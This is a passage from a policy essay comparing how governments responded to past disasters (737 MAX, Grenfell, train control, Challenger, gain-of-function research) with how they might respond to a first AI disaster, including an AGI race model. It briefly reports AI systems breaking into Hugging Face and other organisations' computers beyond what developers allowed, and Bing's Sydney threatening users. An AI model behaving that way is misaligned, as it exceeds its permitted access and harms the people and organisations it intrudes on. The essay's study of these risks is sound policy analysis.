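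*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes what the FAA did between the two crashes. Nine days after the first crash, the agency issued an emergency directive telling pilots to use an existing procedure if the aircraft began to push its own nose down. FAA staff had mentioned MCAS in a draft but took the name out. The agency later explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused a crew in an emergency.

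On 3 December FAA staff estimated that, even with the directive, the aircraft could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people, if Boeing did not fix the software. They assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator, compared with the four seconds assumed in FAA guidance. That delay could have been catastrophic in a real flight. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency about the test.

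The estimate implied a fairly small risk in the short term. It was for 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, or one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. At the rate Boeing was delivering aircraft, the fleet would fly for roughly 230 aircraft-years before then, so the chance of another crash was 2 or 3 per cent. However, the fleet had flown for only about 170 aircraft-years before the Lion Air crash. At the estimated rate, the chance of a crash that early was about 2 per cent. Either Lion Air had been very unlucky, or the FAA was relying on its directive to make the aircraft many times safer.

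Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the second crash, defended the decision to keep the aircraft flying. According to Aerospace America, he told Congress that the agency had considered the directive sufficient. He also said the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash, but later wrote to the committee that it had known a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS.

By 12 March 2019, China, Australia, Britain, France and Germany had grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA said that evening that it had found no basis for doing so. The next morning Boeing showed FAA officials the overlaid flight paths of the two planes that had crashed, along with evidence from the wreckage, and the FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that tightened the certification of new aircraft. Two years later Congress exempted the newest versions of the 737 MAX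 from one of the law's requirements, in return for other safety improvements.

### Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower

On 3 July 2009 a fire in Lakanal House, a block of flats in south London, killed six people. The fire spread up the outside of the building, which had combustible panels below the windows, and falling debris started more fires on lower floors.

According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, the government asked BRE, a building research company, to investigate whether the fire had exposed a defect in the building regulations or the official guidance. Eleven days after the fire, Brian Martin, the official mainly responsible for the guidance, wrote that he saw no need to change it. Two weeks later he stopped the investigation, partly because the police and the London Fire Brigade had their own. BRE then tested the cladding panels for the police and the fire brigade.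 The panels burned so fiercely that BRE feared another test would damage its equipment.

That December the head of the London Fire Brigade asked the government to tell housing providers across the country to check their panels. The government sent councils a letter reminding them of the guidance, but did not ask them to check anything.

In March 2013 the coroner who had held the inquests called the guidance "a most difficult document to use" and asked the government to make it clearer, especially on fire spreading over the outside of buildings. The minister, Eric Pickles, replied that a new edition should appear in 2016 or 2017. In 2015 officials merged this work into a much wider review, which they expected to last until 2019. The government required departments to remove two existing rules for every new one, and later three, so officials hoped that savings elsewhere would make the changes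 more acceptable. The government exempted fire safety from this policy only after the next disaster.

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in west London killed 72 people. A refurbishment finished the year before had covered the tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily.

The inquiry concluded that officials could have learned lessons from the Lakanal House fire that might have improved the rules before Grenfell Tower was refurbished. It did not say that this would have prevented the Grenfell fire, and it acknowledged that the fires differed in some respects. It also found that manufacturers had misled buyers about how their products behaved in a fire, a problem that clearer guidance would only partly have solved. In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new tall blocks of flats, and in 2022 Parliament passed a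 law creating a building safety regulator. The UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026) shows that ministers were still carrying out the inquiry's recommendations nine years after the fire.

### Decades of preventable train accidents

In August 1969 two commuter trains collided near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people and injuring 43. The NTSB then began recommending what became positive train control, according to Progressive Railroading. The system automatically stops a train that is about to hit another, take a curve too fast or enter track where people are working. The NTSB (2021) counts 154 accidents between 1969 and 2019 that the system would have prevented. Those accidents killed 305 people and injured 6,883, according to Trains.

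In the worst known of these accidents, on 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Both chambers of Congress had passed versions of a rail safety bill before the crash, and President Bush signed the final law about a month after it. The law required train control by the end of 2015 on lines that carried passengers or certain poisonous chemicals.

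Installing the system took 12 years and about $15 billion, according to Fortune (2023). In the Los Angeles Times' *Off track on safer trains* (2013), NTSB member Robert Sumwalt was still urging railways to meet the deadline. In 2015 Congress moved the deadline to 2018 and let railways apply for two more years. During the installation, derailments killed eight people in Philadelphia in 2015 and three at DuPont, Washington, in 2017. The NTSB told Congress that working train control would have stopped the DuPont train before it reached the curve. The railways met the final deadline at the end of 2020.

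James Hall, a former chairman of the NTSB, blamed the long wait before 2008 on a "tombstone mentality", but cost is a better reason for delay here than in the other two cases. The accidents that train control could have prevented killed about six people a year, so 30 years of the system would save about 180 lives at more than $80 million each, before counting injuries, damage and running costs. The US Department of Transportation values a life saved at less than $15 million. Train collisions had also fallen sharply since 1975 without the system. Some of the delay may therefore have been a reasonable refusal to pay for an expensive remedy, like the FAA's refusal to require infant seats.

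### Explaining the first disaster away

After both 737 MAX crashes, Boeing and the FAA put much of the blame on the pilots. Pilots' actions contribute to many accidents, but Boeing had designed the aircraft assuming that pilots would correct any failure of the MCAS software. A month after the Lion Air crash, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the software and a trained pilot were both "part of the system". If so, a crew that could not cope was evidence of a fault in the system. The committee cites a doctoral thesis that found pilots take 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a sudden shock.

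The train driver at Chatsworth had been texting. The NTSB treated this as an argument for train control, which is designed to stop a train when its driver makes a mistake. Blaming an operator delays prevention only if people don't go on to ask why one person's mistake could kill so many.

Officials also described the first disaster as an isolated event. In February 2019 the FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, briefed two members of Congress on the Lion Air crash and called it a "one-off". Less than a month later the second aircraft crashed. Sir Ken Knight, the British government's chief fire adviser in 2009, also called the downward spread of fire at Lakanal House a "one-off". Martin thought the problem was mainly the building itself, and that a newer edition of the guidance had already dealt with such panels. But thousands of tall buildings predated that edition, and he accepted at the inquiry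 that his department had not concerned itself with them.

Some disasters are isolated. One way to check whether a disaster is isolated is to look for the same component elsewhere, which would have been easy in both cases. Airlines were flying hundreds of aircraft with the same software. The London Fire Brigade had told the government that more than one company supplied panels like those at Lakanal House.

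### Growing used to warning signs

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, after rubber seals in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how engineers and managers had come to accept damage to these seals on earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. When they first found damage, they analysed it, decided that the sealed joint still had a safe margin, and then treated similar damage as expected. When worse damage appeared, they extended the limit of what they accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

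Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed the safety rules, rather than knowingly breaking them to keep to their schedule, as many people had assumed. She argued that the official procedure for accepting risks had itself made the damage seem normal. As in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments on near misses, people took each safe return as evidence of safety.

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart during re-entry, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had made a hole in its wing during launch. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the loss as a maintenance problem. The investigators drew on Vaughan's work and concluded that NASA had not corrected the organisational failings behind the Challenger accident. It had redesigned the seals, which caused no further accidents, but it still came to accept other faults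 in the same way.

British officials also had years of warning. In 2001 BRE tested a wall of polyethylene-cored panels that met Class 0, the official standard for the surface of outer walls. The wall burned very badly, but the standard stayed in the guidance. The 737 MAX fits Vaughan's theory less well, because the aircraft had been in service for only 17 months before the first crash.

### Reports without learning

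Investigations should counter these habits, but they often fail to. In a 2009 article, Birkland called many "lessons learned" reports "fantasy documents". He argued that officials often produce them to show they have done something about a disaster, whether or not anyone has learned from it.

BRE's November 2009 report on recent fires covered Lakanal House but did not mention that the fire had spread downwards. It repeated a stock statement that the building regulations were effective overall. That year, Knight wanted the law to require that competent people assess fire risks in high-risk buildings. An official thought it was too soon to amend the law, and Knight's published report recommended only that the government consider a review.

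In early 2019 the FAA drafted a review of how it had approved MCAS on the 737 MAX. The review found no breach of FAA regulations, which suggests that a manufacturer could follow the rules and still produce a dangerous aircraft. The FAA had already had a warning about this in 2013, when it grounded another Boeing aircraft, the 787, after two battery failures that killed nobody. The NTSB's report the next year found inadequate testing, weak FAA oversight and mistaken technical assumptions. The House committee found much the same problems with the 737 MAX.

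A government can also learn the wrong lesson from a disaster. Birkland argued in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the emergency services had responded fairly well to the attacks of September 2001, given their scale. Congress nevertheless moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security, where the agency lost its responsibility for preparedness. Congress restored that responsibility in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina.

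### A model of repeated disasters

Suppose that a first disaster has a 10 per cent chance of producing a lasting rule. If it fails, the next disaster may have the same chance, a better one or a worse one. Where *p*₁ is the chance after the first disaster, *p*₂ the chance after the second, and so on:

chance of no rule after *n* disasters = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

The table compares three possibilities:

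| Disasters so far | No rule yet, if the chance stays at 10% | No rule yet, if it rises by 10 points each time | No rule yet, if it halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 50% | 83% |
| 5 | 59% | 15% | 82% |
| 10 | 35% | 0% | 81% |

The chance that a disaster leads to a new rule might rise with each disaster, because evidence accumulates and campaigners have a proposal ready. It might instead halve each time, because people get used to the disasters or opponents get better at resisting. If it halves, the first disaster offers the best chance of a rule, and there is an 81 per cent chance that the rule never comes, however many disasters follow.

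The 737 MAX looks like an extreme version of the rising pattern. The first crash led to a reminder for pilots, and the second to a worldwide grounding and a new law. The second crash was so similar that it was hard to keep calling the first a one-off. The fires at Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower also fit, but the second killed 12 times as many people, so the death toll may have mattered more than the repetition.

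Train control fits none of the three. Even if only 50 of the 154 preventable accidents happened before the 2008 law, and each had a 10 per cent chance of leading to a law, the chance of having no law by then would have been about 1 in 200. The true chance must have been far lower for most of these accidents, which killed two people each on average. The Chatsworth crash was much deadlier and happened when a bill was nearly finished. Repeated mass shootings in the United States have not clearly made new federal restrictions more likely.

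People can also seem to be growing numb to repeated disasters when their attitudes haven't changed. Suppose half of all dangers have a steady 20 per cent chance of producing a rule after each disaster, and the other half have no chance because opponents of a rule are too strong. The average chance is 10 per cent at first. After five disasters, many of the dangers that were easier to regulate have rules, so the average chance for the rest is about 5 per cent. The cases in this section have the opposite bias, because all of them ended in a rule.

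### When each disaster is worse than the last

Suppose now that the first disaster kills 10 people, each later one kills three times as many as the one before, and a rule prevents all further disasters. Without a rule, five disasters would kill 1,210 people. The expected number of deaths is about 840 if the chance of a rule after each disaster stays at 10 per cent, 480 if it starts there and rises by 10 points each time, and 1,010 if it starts there and halves each time.

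Even if the chance of a rule change rises with each disaster, the fifth disaster accounts for about half of the expected deaths, despite having only a 30 per cent chance of happening. When the chance of a rule change stays at 10 per cent, each further disaster that is at least 12 per cent deadlier than the one before adds more expected deaths. Governments may therefore lose more by waiting for stronger evidence than they gain from it.

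Deadlier disasters may be more likely to produce rules, as Chatsworth and Grenfell suggest. If so, the model underestimates the chance that a rule will eventually come, but an eventual rule does not help the people who die in the disaster that prompts it. If the third disaster would be too large to recover from, only the first two can lead to a rule in time. The chance that neither produces one is 81 per cent if the chance of a rule stays the same after the first, 72 per cent if it rises and nearly 86 per cent if it halves. With so few disasters, the chance that the first one produces a rule matters more than how quickly that chance improves.

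## Whether a first AI disaster would bring preventive rules

People who expect AI to become far more dangerous disagree about whether governments would use an early disaster to prevent a later one. The pessimists make five claims:

1. A clear early disaster may never happen.
2. If one does, people may not recognise AI as the cause.
3. If they do, they may learn a lesson about weak AI systems that does little about stronger ones.
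4. Governments respond badly even to disasters that everybody notices.
5. Competition between AI developers, and between countries, would carry on regardless.

Any one of these five obstacles could stop a disaster from producing useful rules, so the pessimists don't need to be right about all of them. But most are only possibilities, so they make a good response less likely without ruling it out.

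### The argument from COVID-19

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development. In 2022 he cited gain-of-function research as a reason for pessimism about whether an AI disaster would bring preventive rules. In this research, scientists alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. The work might help to predict or treat natural outbreaks, but an altered pathogen could escape from a laboratory. COVID-19 had killed millions of people and nobody had ruled out a laboratory leak, yet governments were still paying for such research.

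Soares thought a ban on gain-of-function research should have been easy to agree on after a pandemic. Few scientists do the research, much of the money is public and no large industry depends on it. AI has enormous commercial backing, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. He reasoned that if governments could not agree on this ban, they would not manage the much harder job of coordinating on AI.

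One case is weak evidence, as critics told Soares at the time, because a government can be competent at one task and incompetent at another. COVID-19 was also an unusual test, because scientists still disagree about where the virus came from, so the process stalled before governments had to choose a remedy. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky reply that even a remote chance that the research had killed millions should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, since the world would lose so little by banning them.

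### What the United States has done since

American policy on gain-of-function research has changed a good deal since Soares made his argument. In May 2025 President Trump ordered restrictions on federal money for it. According to WBHM's *Trump restricts funding for ‘gain-of-function’ research*, White House official Will Scharf said that "many people believe" such research was a key cause of the pandemic. In July 2026 the government replaced oversight rules from 2024 with a full policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (ASPR, 2026). The policy prohibits federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the United States and abroad, according to the health department (HHS). The director of the National Institutes of Health called it the first explicit prohibition in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk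 Life Sciences Research* (2026).

The policy bans funding for seven kinds of experiment, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade the immune system, and reviving extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and their eligibility for new life science grants for up to five years.

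The ban, which was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, has large gaps. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that it covers only federally supported work, and that officials will "explore" what to do about private research. Other countries can continue as before unless they depend on American funding.

The policy may also stop useful work. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, said in an article carried by Huxiu that the wording could prove too loose or too strict. Forty projects that the government paused in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology says the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

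Soares's evidence is therefore weaker than it was in 2022, although he was asking for a global ban and there still isn't one. The American ban came more than five years after the pandemic began, and a change of government probably did more to bring it about than any new evidence. At his confirmation hearing, the head of the National Institutes of Health had promised stricter oversight. This fits John Kingdon's account of policy windows. It also fits an argument that Soares considered but doubted, that governments would do better once people who worried about a risk held senior posts.

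The US government restricted this research faster after near misses in 2014 than it did after the pandemic. Government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and although nobody had fallen ill, the Obama administration paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments within months. Officials replaced the pause with a review process in 2017. The 2026 ban could also be temporary, because it is an executive policy that a later president could withdraw without congressional approval.

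### Whether people would recognise the warning

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in 2025 that campaigners should stop hoping that a disaster will persuade the public. She imagined an AI system that runs equipment in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this will reduce cost and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty software update. A family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the common cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest, and some are arguing about whether doctors should have kept those patients alive.

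Elmore thinks people respond to a warning only if it can overturn beliefs they already hold. She had followed debates about whether a machine could learn language without built-in rules of grammar, so when she first saw ChatGPT hold a conversation, she concluded that AI was advancing much faster than she had thought. Within months she had left her job to campaign, unlike most people who tried ChatGPT.

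Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes supports her argument, because attention led to more action where specialists were ready to explain what had happened and what to do. Her hospital story is less convincing as a forecast. If one system ran the equipment in every hospital, its supplier would have records from all of them, and investigators might connect the deaths within days.

The essayist Gwern Branwen has called the idea of a warning shot circular. People say they will take the danger seriously once there is a warning shot, but by a warning shot they mean an event that makes them take the danger seriously. He also pointed out that a harmless failure tends to look silly. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. Many people found this funny, Microsoft adjusted the chatbot, and later examples were no longer news.

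Defining a warning shot as an event that *could* persuade people avoids the circularity, but not the problem of ridicule. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that a near miss with no visible damage often reassures people. But Sydney's threats were only loosely a near miss, because the chatbot could not carry them out.

### Whether they would learn the right lesson

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the disasters people could learn from will involve the wrong kind of AI. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the book's website, says that "Superintelligences don’t give warning shots", because a system able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive. A disaster that leaves survivors to write new rules would therefore almost certainly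 come from a much weaker system.

They give the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might say that bad people were the danger all along, and that the world needs better AI to defend against pandemics. Or the companies might say that the AI helped because it was too stupid to notice the terrorist's trick, so the remedy is a smarter AI.

Engineers might not learn much either. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers usually can't trace bad behaviour to a particular part of a system, so they retrain the system until the behaviour becomes rare.

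The argument holds only if few AI systems fall between harmless and unstoppable. If capabilities rise gradually, some systems should be competent enough to frighten people but still fail. Fairly capable systems can fail in public, as two unreleased OpenAI models did in July 2026 when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test.

Governments can also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster and still adopt useful rules. The drug law that followed thalidomide dealt mainly with a different problem, yet it has lasted. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of September 2001. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to overthrow its government and used the opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, if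 enough officials were prepared beforehand.

Soares's colleagues Barnett and Scher (2025) have worked on that preparation. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they want governments to build an "off switch" before agreeing to use it. The switch would consist of the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. Elmore, Yudkowsky and Soares are all less fatalistic than they first seem, because they expect a disaster to help if people have prepared for it.

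### A race in which the cost of disaster cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has a different reason for pessimism. Its two players understand the danger perfectly well and race anyway. Each is trying to be first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work humans can. Their expected payoffs are:

deploying first = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

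coming second = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

*V* is the value of AGI, and π is the chance that it behaves as intended. If it doesn't, each player loses *D* in the resulting catastrophe. *I* is the cost of building AGI, and *S* is the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second.

A player deploys once going first is worth more than coming second. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. The player deploys when

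*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

Suppose AGI costs $1 trillion to build, has an even chance of being safe, and brings the loser nothing. Each player will deploy it once it is worth more than $2 trillion, whether a catastrophe would cost each of them $10 trillion or $100 trillion. Without a rival, deploying would be worthwhile only above $12 trillion in the milder case and $102 trillion in the worse one. The paper calls the range between the thresholds with and without a rival the "suicide region", where players deploy although they expect to lose by it.

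In this model, a warning shot that only convinces the players that *D* is larger at best changes nothing and can make matters worse. If each player thinks its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, then with *D* at $10 trillion the threshold falls from $2 trillion to zero, because each would rather take the risk itself than leave it to the other.

The cancellation depends on assuming that the rival will deploy anyway. Suppose instead that, if one player holds back, the other deploys with probability *r*, and that otherwise nobody gains or loses. With *S* at zero, the threshold becomes

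*V* > (*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − π)*D*) / π

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Threshold if catastrophe costs $10 trillion | Threshold if it costs $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 trillion | $2 trillion |
| 90% | $3 trillion | $12 trillion |
| 50% | $7 trillion | $52 trillion |
| 0% | $12 trillion | $102 trillion |

If there is even a 10 per cent chance that the rival would also hold back, the size of the disaster, *D*, matters again. A warning shot that raises *D* from $10 trillion to $100 trillion then quadruples the threshold.

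The paper's justification for its assumption is that the race has already begun. It contrasts its result with that of a 2025 RAND model, in which the players choose between restraint and racing at the outset, and restraint becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Which model is more accurate depends largely on whether American and Chinese leaders believe the other side would ever stop, and inspections could affect that belief. According to the paper, inspections should calm the race while AGI is still distant, but could set off a sprint once one side learns that the other is close.

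The paper treats a warning shot as information about the size of a catastrophe, but an accident is at least as likely to change what the players believe about π, the probability that AGI is safe. If they lowered their estimate to 10 per cent, the original threshold would rise from $2 trillion to $10 trillion, because they would expect to gain less from building AGI.

The result also weakens if the loser gets a share of the value. If whoever comes second gets 40 per cent, the threshold is again $10 trillion. The paper therefore recommends agreements to share the gains, and deposits that developers would forfeit if they deployed AGI without a safety certificate. To deter developers fully, the deposit would have to be twice what global ruin would cost each player. By the paper's own admission, nobody could pay that much, but smaller deposits would still help. By the paper's reasoning, then,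 a warning shot could slow the race by persuading governments to adopt such measures.

### Nuclear weapons and leaders' own safety

Governments have sometimes restrained themselves in the middle of an arms race. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within a year they had set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a treaty with Britain, still in force, that bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

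The Cuban missile crisis was a near miss that led rival powers to adopt lasting regulation, which is more than the pessimists would expect. The success was limited, since both sides kept testing nuclear weapons underground and built many more of them. They had also been negotiating a test ban since 1958, so they had a proposal ready.

Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was easier in some ways than limiting AI would be. Both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and many of those countries relied on one of them for protection. Enriched uranium is also hard to make. Nobody earns a profit by adding to a nuclear arsenal, whereas a more capable AI system can bring in more money up to the point where it becomes dangerous. Governments have found it easiest to ban things that few people badly wanted or that had good substitutes, such as the chemicals that damaged the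 ozone layer.

A more hopeful argument from 2026 is that mass shootings and industrial accidents are the wrong comparison because they seldom threaten the people in power. A senator who votes against a mine safety bill is unlikely to die in a mine explosion, but could die in a catastrophe involving advanced AI. Leaders who understood this would treat AI as they treat the threat of war, perhaps even before a disaster.

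Leaders take threats to their own survival seriously, but we can't infer from this how they will respond. American officials understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had exploded one, and they tried to build it before Germany did. In the race model, which makes the same point more formally, a danger that a leader shares with everyone else is a reason for restraint only if restraint would reduce the danger.

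Governments also sometimes pass safety laws without a disaster. Congress passed the car safety laws of 1966, for example, without any particular crash to prompt them. Job losses or some other effect of AI might similarly create support for rules, though rules meant to protect jobs might do little about loss of control.

### How far the gun comparison holds

American gun law is the obvious example for people who doubt that disasters change policy, but it applies to AI only where the politics are similar.

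| Feature | American guns | Advanced AI | Rules for AI, compared with guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | About a third of adults own one | A few companies build the strongest systems | Easier, except for models anyone can download |
| Constitutional protection | Individual right to own a gun | Free speech claims that courts have barely tested | Probably easier |
| Organised interests | Millions of committed owners | Rich companies with few committed voters | Unclear |
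| Party division | Deep | Shallower so far | Easier for now |
| Rivalry with other states | None | Strong, above all with China | Harder |
| Speed of change | Slow | Fast | Harder |
| Repetition | Shootings recur, and the country can respond each time | Some harms recur, but the worst could be final | Depends on the harm |

The most important difference between guns and AI is probably who owns them. A gun law requires millions of voters to give something up or accept new checks, while a rule about testing the largest AI systems would apply directly to a handful of firms. The advantage of regulating so few owners disappears once a developer publishes a model's files, because people can copy them and no government can buy back the copies as Australia bought back guns.

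The US Constitution has so far been a smaller obstacle to AI rules than to gun laws. Developers can argue that the right to free speech protects their systems' output, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument for a chatbot at an early stage of a lawsuit. Rules on testing or security would restrict speech less directly than rules on what a chatbot may say.

The AI industry lacks the NRA's kind of power because few of its users, though they like the product, would vote against a senator over a safety test. But it has money and few members, which makes it easy to organise by Mancur Olson's reasoning. In 2025 AI investors and executives launched a campaign fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. The industry is also less united than gun owners. By late August 2026 about 1,370 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement calling for the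 American government to lead on global safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026). That division matters if Hurka's findings about European gun debates carry over to AI, because reform never passed in those debates when its opponents were united.

The parties are less divided on AI than on guns, but a disaster could change that. WBHM reports that gain-of-function research was already controversial before COVID-19 and became especially polarised during it. AI could become polarised too if a disaster hurt one party's supporters more than the other's, or involved a company close to one party.

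Rivalry with China has no equivalent in gun law. Australia could ban semi-automatic rifles whether or not Indonesia did the same. In the Washington Examiner article, Joe Borelli, a former Republican leader on New York's city council, uses gain-of-function research as a reason to regulate AI sooner. He wants to require companies to report AI incidents, but thinks setting a pace for American AI would be futile unless China accepted one too. His reporting rule doesn't need China's agreement, and neither do many other preventive measures. The objection applies mainly to rules that would slow the most advanced work.

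Speed matters because a rule can be out of date before it takes effect. A rule that names a particular AI technique may be out of date within three years, much sooner than a ban on a type of rifle, which can still make sense after thirty. The full policy on gain-of-function research came 14 months after Trump's order. Under that policy, a group of agencies will monitor biological research that uses AI, but funding for it is not prohibited, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

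### The comparison as an argument against AI rules

Gun-rights supporters can use the comparison with gun law to argue against AI rules. Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* attacks a campaign group's proposals to ban superintelligence and license advanced AI development, saying that "anti-gun logic fails when applied to other situations too". The article accepts that a ban might work for a short time because large data centres are hard to hide. But it expects computing power to keep getting cheaper until people can do at home what now takes a data centre, just as anyone with a 3D printer can already make gun parts.

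That is a good argument against relying on a ban forever, but a much weaker one against a ban meant to buy time, since a few years' delay could be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer. The article's own alternatives include prohibiting AI from controlling dams, power plants and, in most situations, weapons. These are also preventive rules that somebody would have to enforce. RAND's review of the evidence also found that not all gun laws fail.

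The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case against drastic measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society about as gradually as electricity did, because hospitals, firms and governments adapt slowly however quickly the technology improves. Mistakes would then show up while still small enough to correct. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few systems. They would rather build resilience, the ability of societies to withstand and repair harm, and support measures such as better reporting of AI failures.

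If they are right, a government that declined to halt AI development after a first accident might be making a considered choice, as the FAA did on infant seats. A halt would delay new medicines and slow the spread of self-driving cars. If those cars crash less often than human drivers, slowing their spread could lead to more deaths. But an accident can happen before society adopts the technology, which weakens their case. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. Slow adoption limits the harm from AI that people choose to use, but does much less to limit the harm from a system that gets out of its developer's control.

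Unlike the FAA, a government considering a halt has no past catastrophes to count, so the dispute is mainly about how likely one is. Someone who puts the chance near zero will see only drawbacks in a halt, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent will accept a long delay to reduce it. A first disaster might bring those estimates closer together, but only if both sides had said beforehand what would change their minds.

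### A different comparison for each kind of harm

"An AI disaster" could mean several quite different events, and no single set of past cases fits them all.

| Kind of harm | Closest past cases | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A product repeatedly injures its users | Medicines, cars | An identifiable maker and many similar cases |
| Individuals misuse a model that anyone can download | Guns | Many owners, and politicians can blame the user |
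| A system fails in a hospital, bank or power grid | Air crashes, oil spills | One operator, and investigators can look for a cause |
| Someone uses AI to start an epidemic | Gain-of-function research after COVID-19 | People may never agree on the origin |
| Rival states build systems they may not be able to control | Nuclear weapons | Few builders, strong rivalry and possibly no second chance |

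The comparison with gun law is most useful for disasters caused by deliberate misuse of AI. After an attack using AI, opponents of new rules could argue, as opponents of gun control do after a shooting, that criminals will ignore the rules and that law-abiding users should not suffer. The comparison is a poor guide to injuries caused by AI products, because governments have a better record of responding to product injuries. American law already requires companies to prove drugs safe before selling them, and a legislature could apply much the same rule to AI products.

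A loss-of-control incident that does little damage is harder to classify. Investigators could treat it like the battery failures that grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013, as a fault for the manufacturer to find and fix. People who fear superintelligence would instead compare it to the Cuban missile crisis and want talks with China. A government could have the company fix the fault and also pursue talks, but the fix is much easier, and once it is done, officials may feel less need to start the talks.

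## How governments responded to harmful AI incidents

In September 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, gave his explanation for the lack of American AI rules. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," he said in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). By then people had used AI to make sexual images of real women and children, teenagers who confided in chatbots had killed themselves, and AI models had broken into the computers of companies and governments. The responses were very uneven:

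| Incidents | Cause | Victims | Time to main response | Main response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images made with AI | People misusing image tools | Women and children in the pictures | 11 months from the Grok scandal | EU ban on the tools | Binding |
| Deaths of young chatbot users | Disputed; families blame the chatbots' design | Teenagers whose parents spoke publicly | About 20 months from the first well-known death | State safety rules | Binding in some states |
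| Tumbler Ridge shooting | A killer whose account OpenAI had banned | Eight people killed | Weeks | New company policy on calling the police | Voluntary |
| Break-ins by AI models | Models going beyond what developers allowed | Companies and public bodies | About two months from the Hugging Face intrusion | White House accord | Voluntary |

The voluntary responses came much faster than the binding ones. As of early December 2026, less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face intrusion, and neither the Grok scandal nor the first chatbot death had led to a law that quickly.

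### Incidents with identifiable victims

"Nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, have been online since 2019. In 2023, boys in Almendralejo, Spain, used one on pictures of more than 20 girls. But the EU's AI Act, adopted the following year, did not ban such apps. At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

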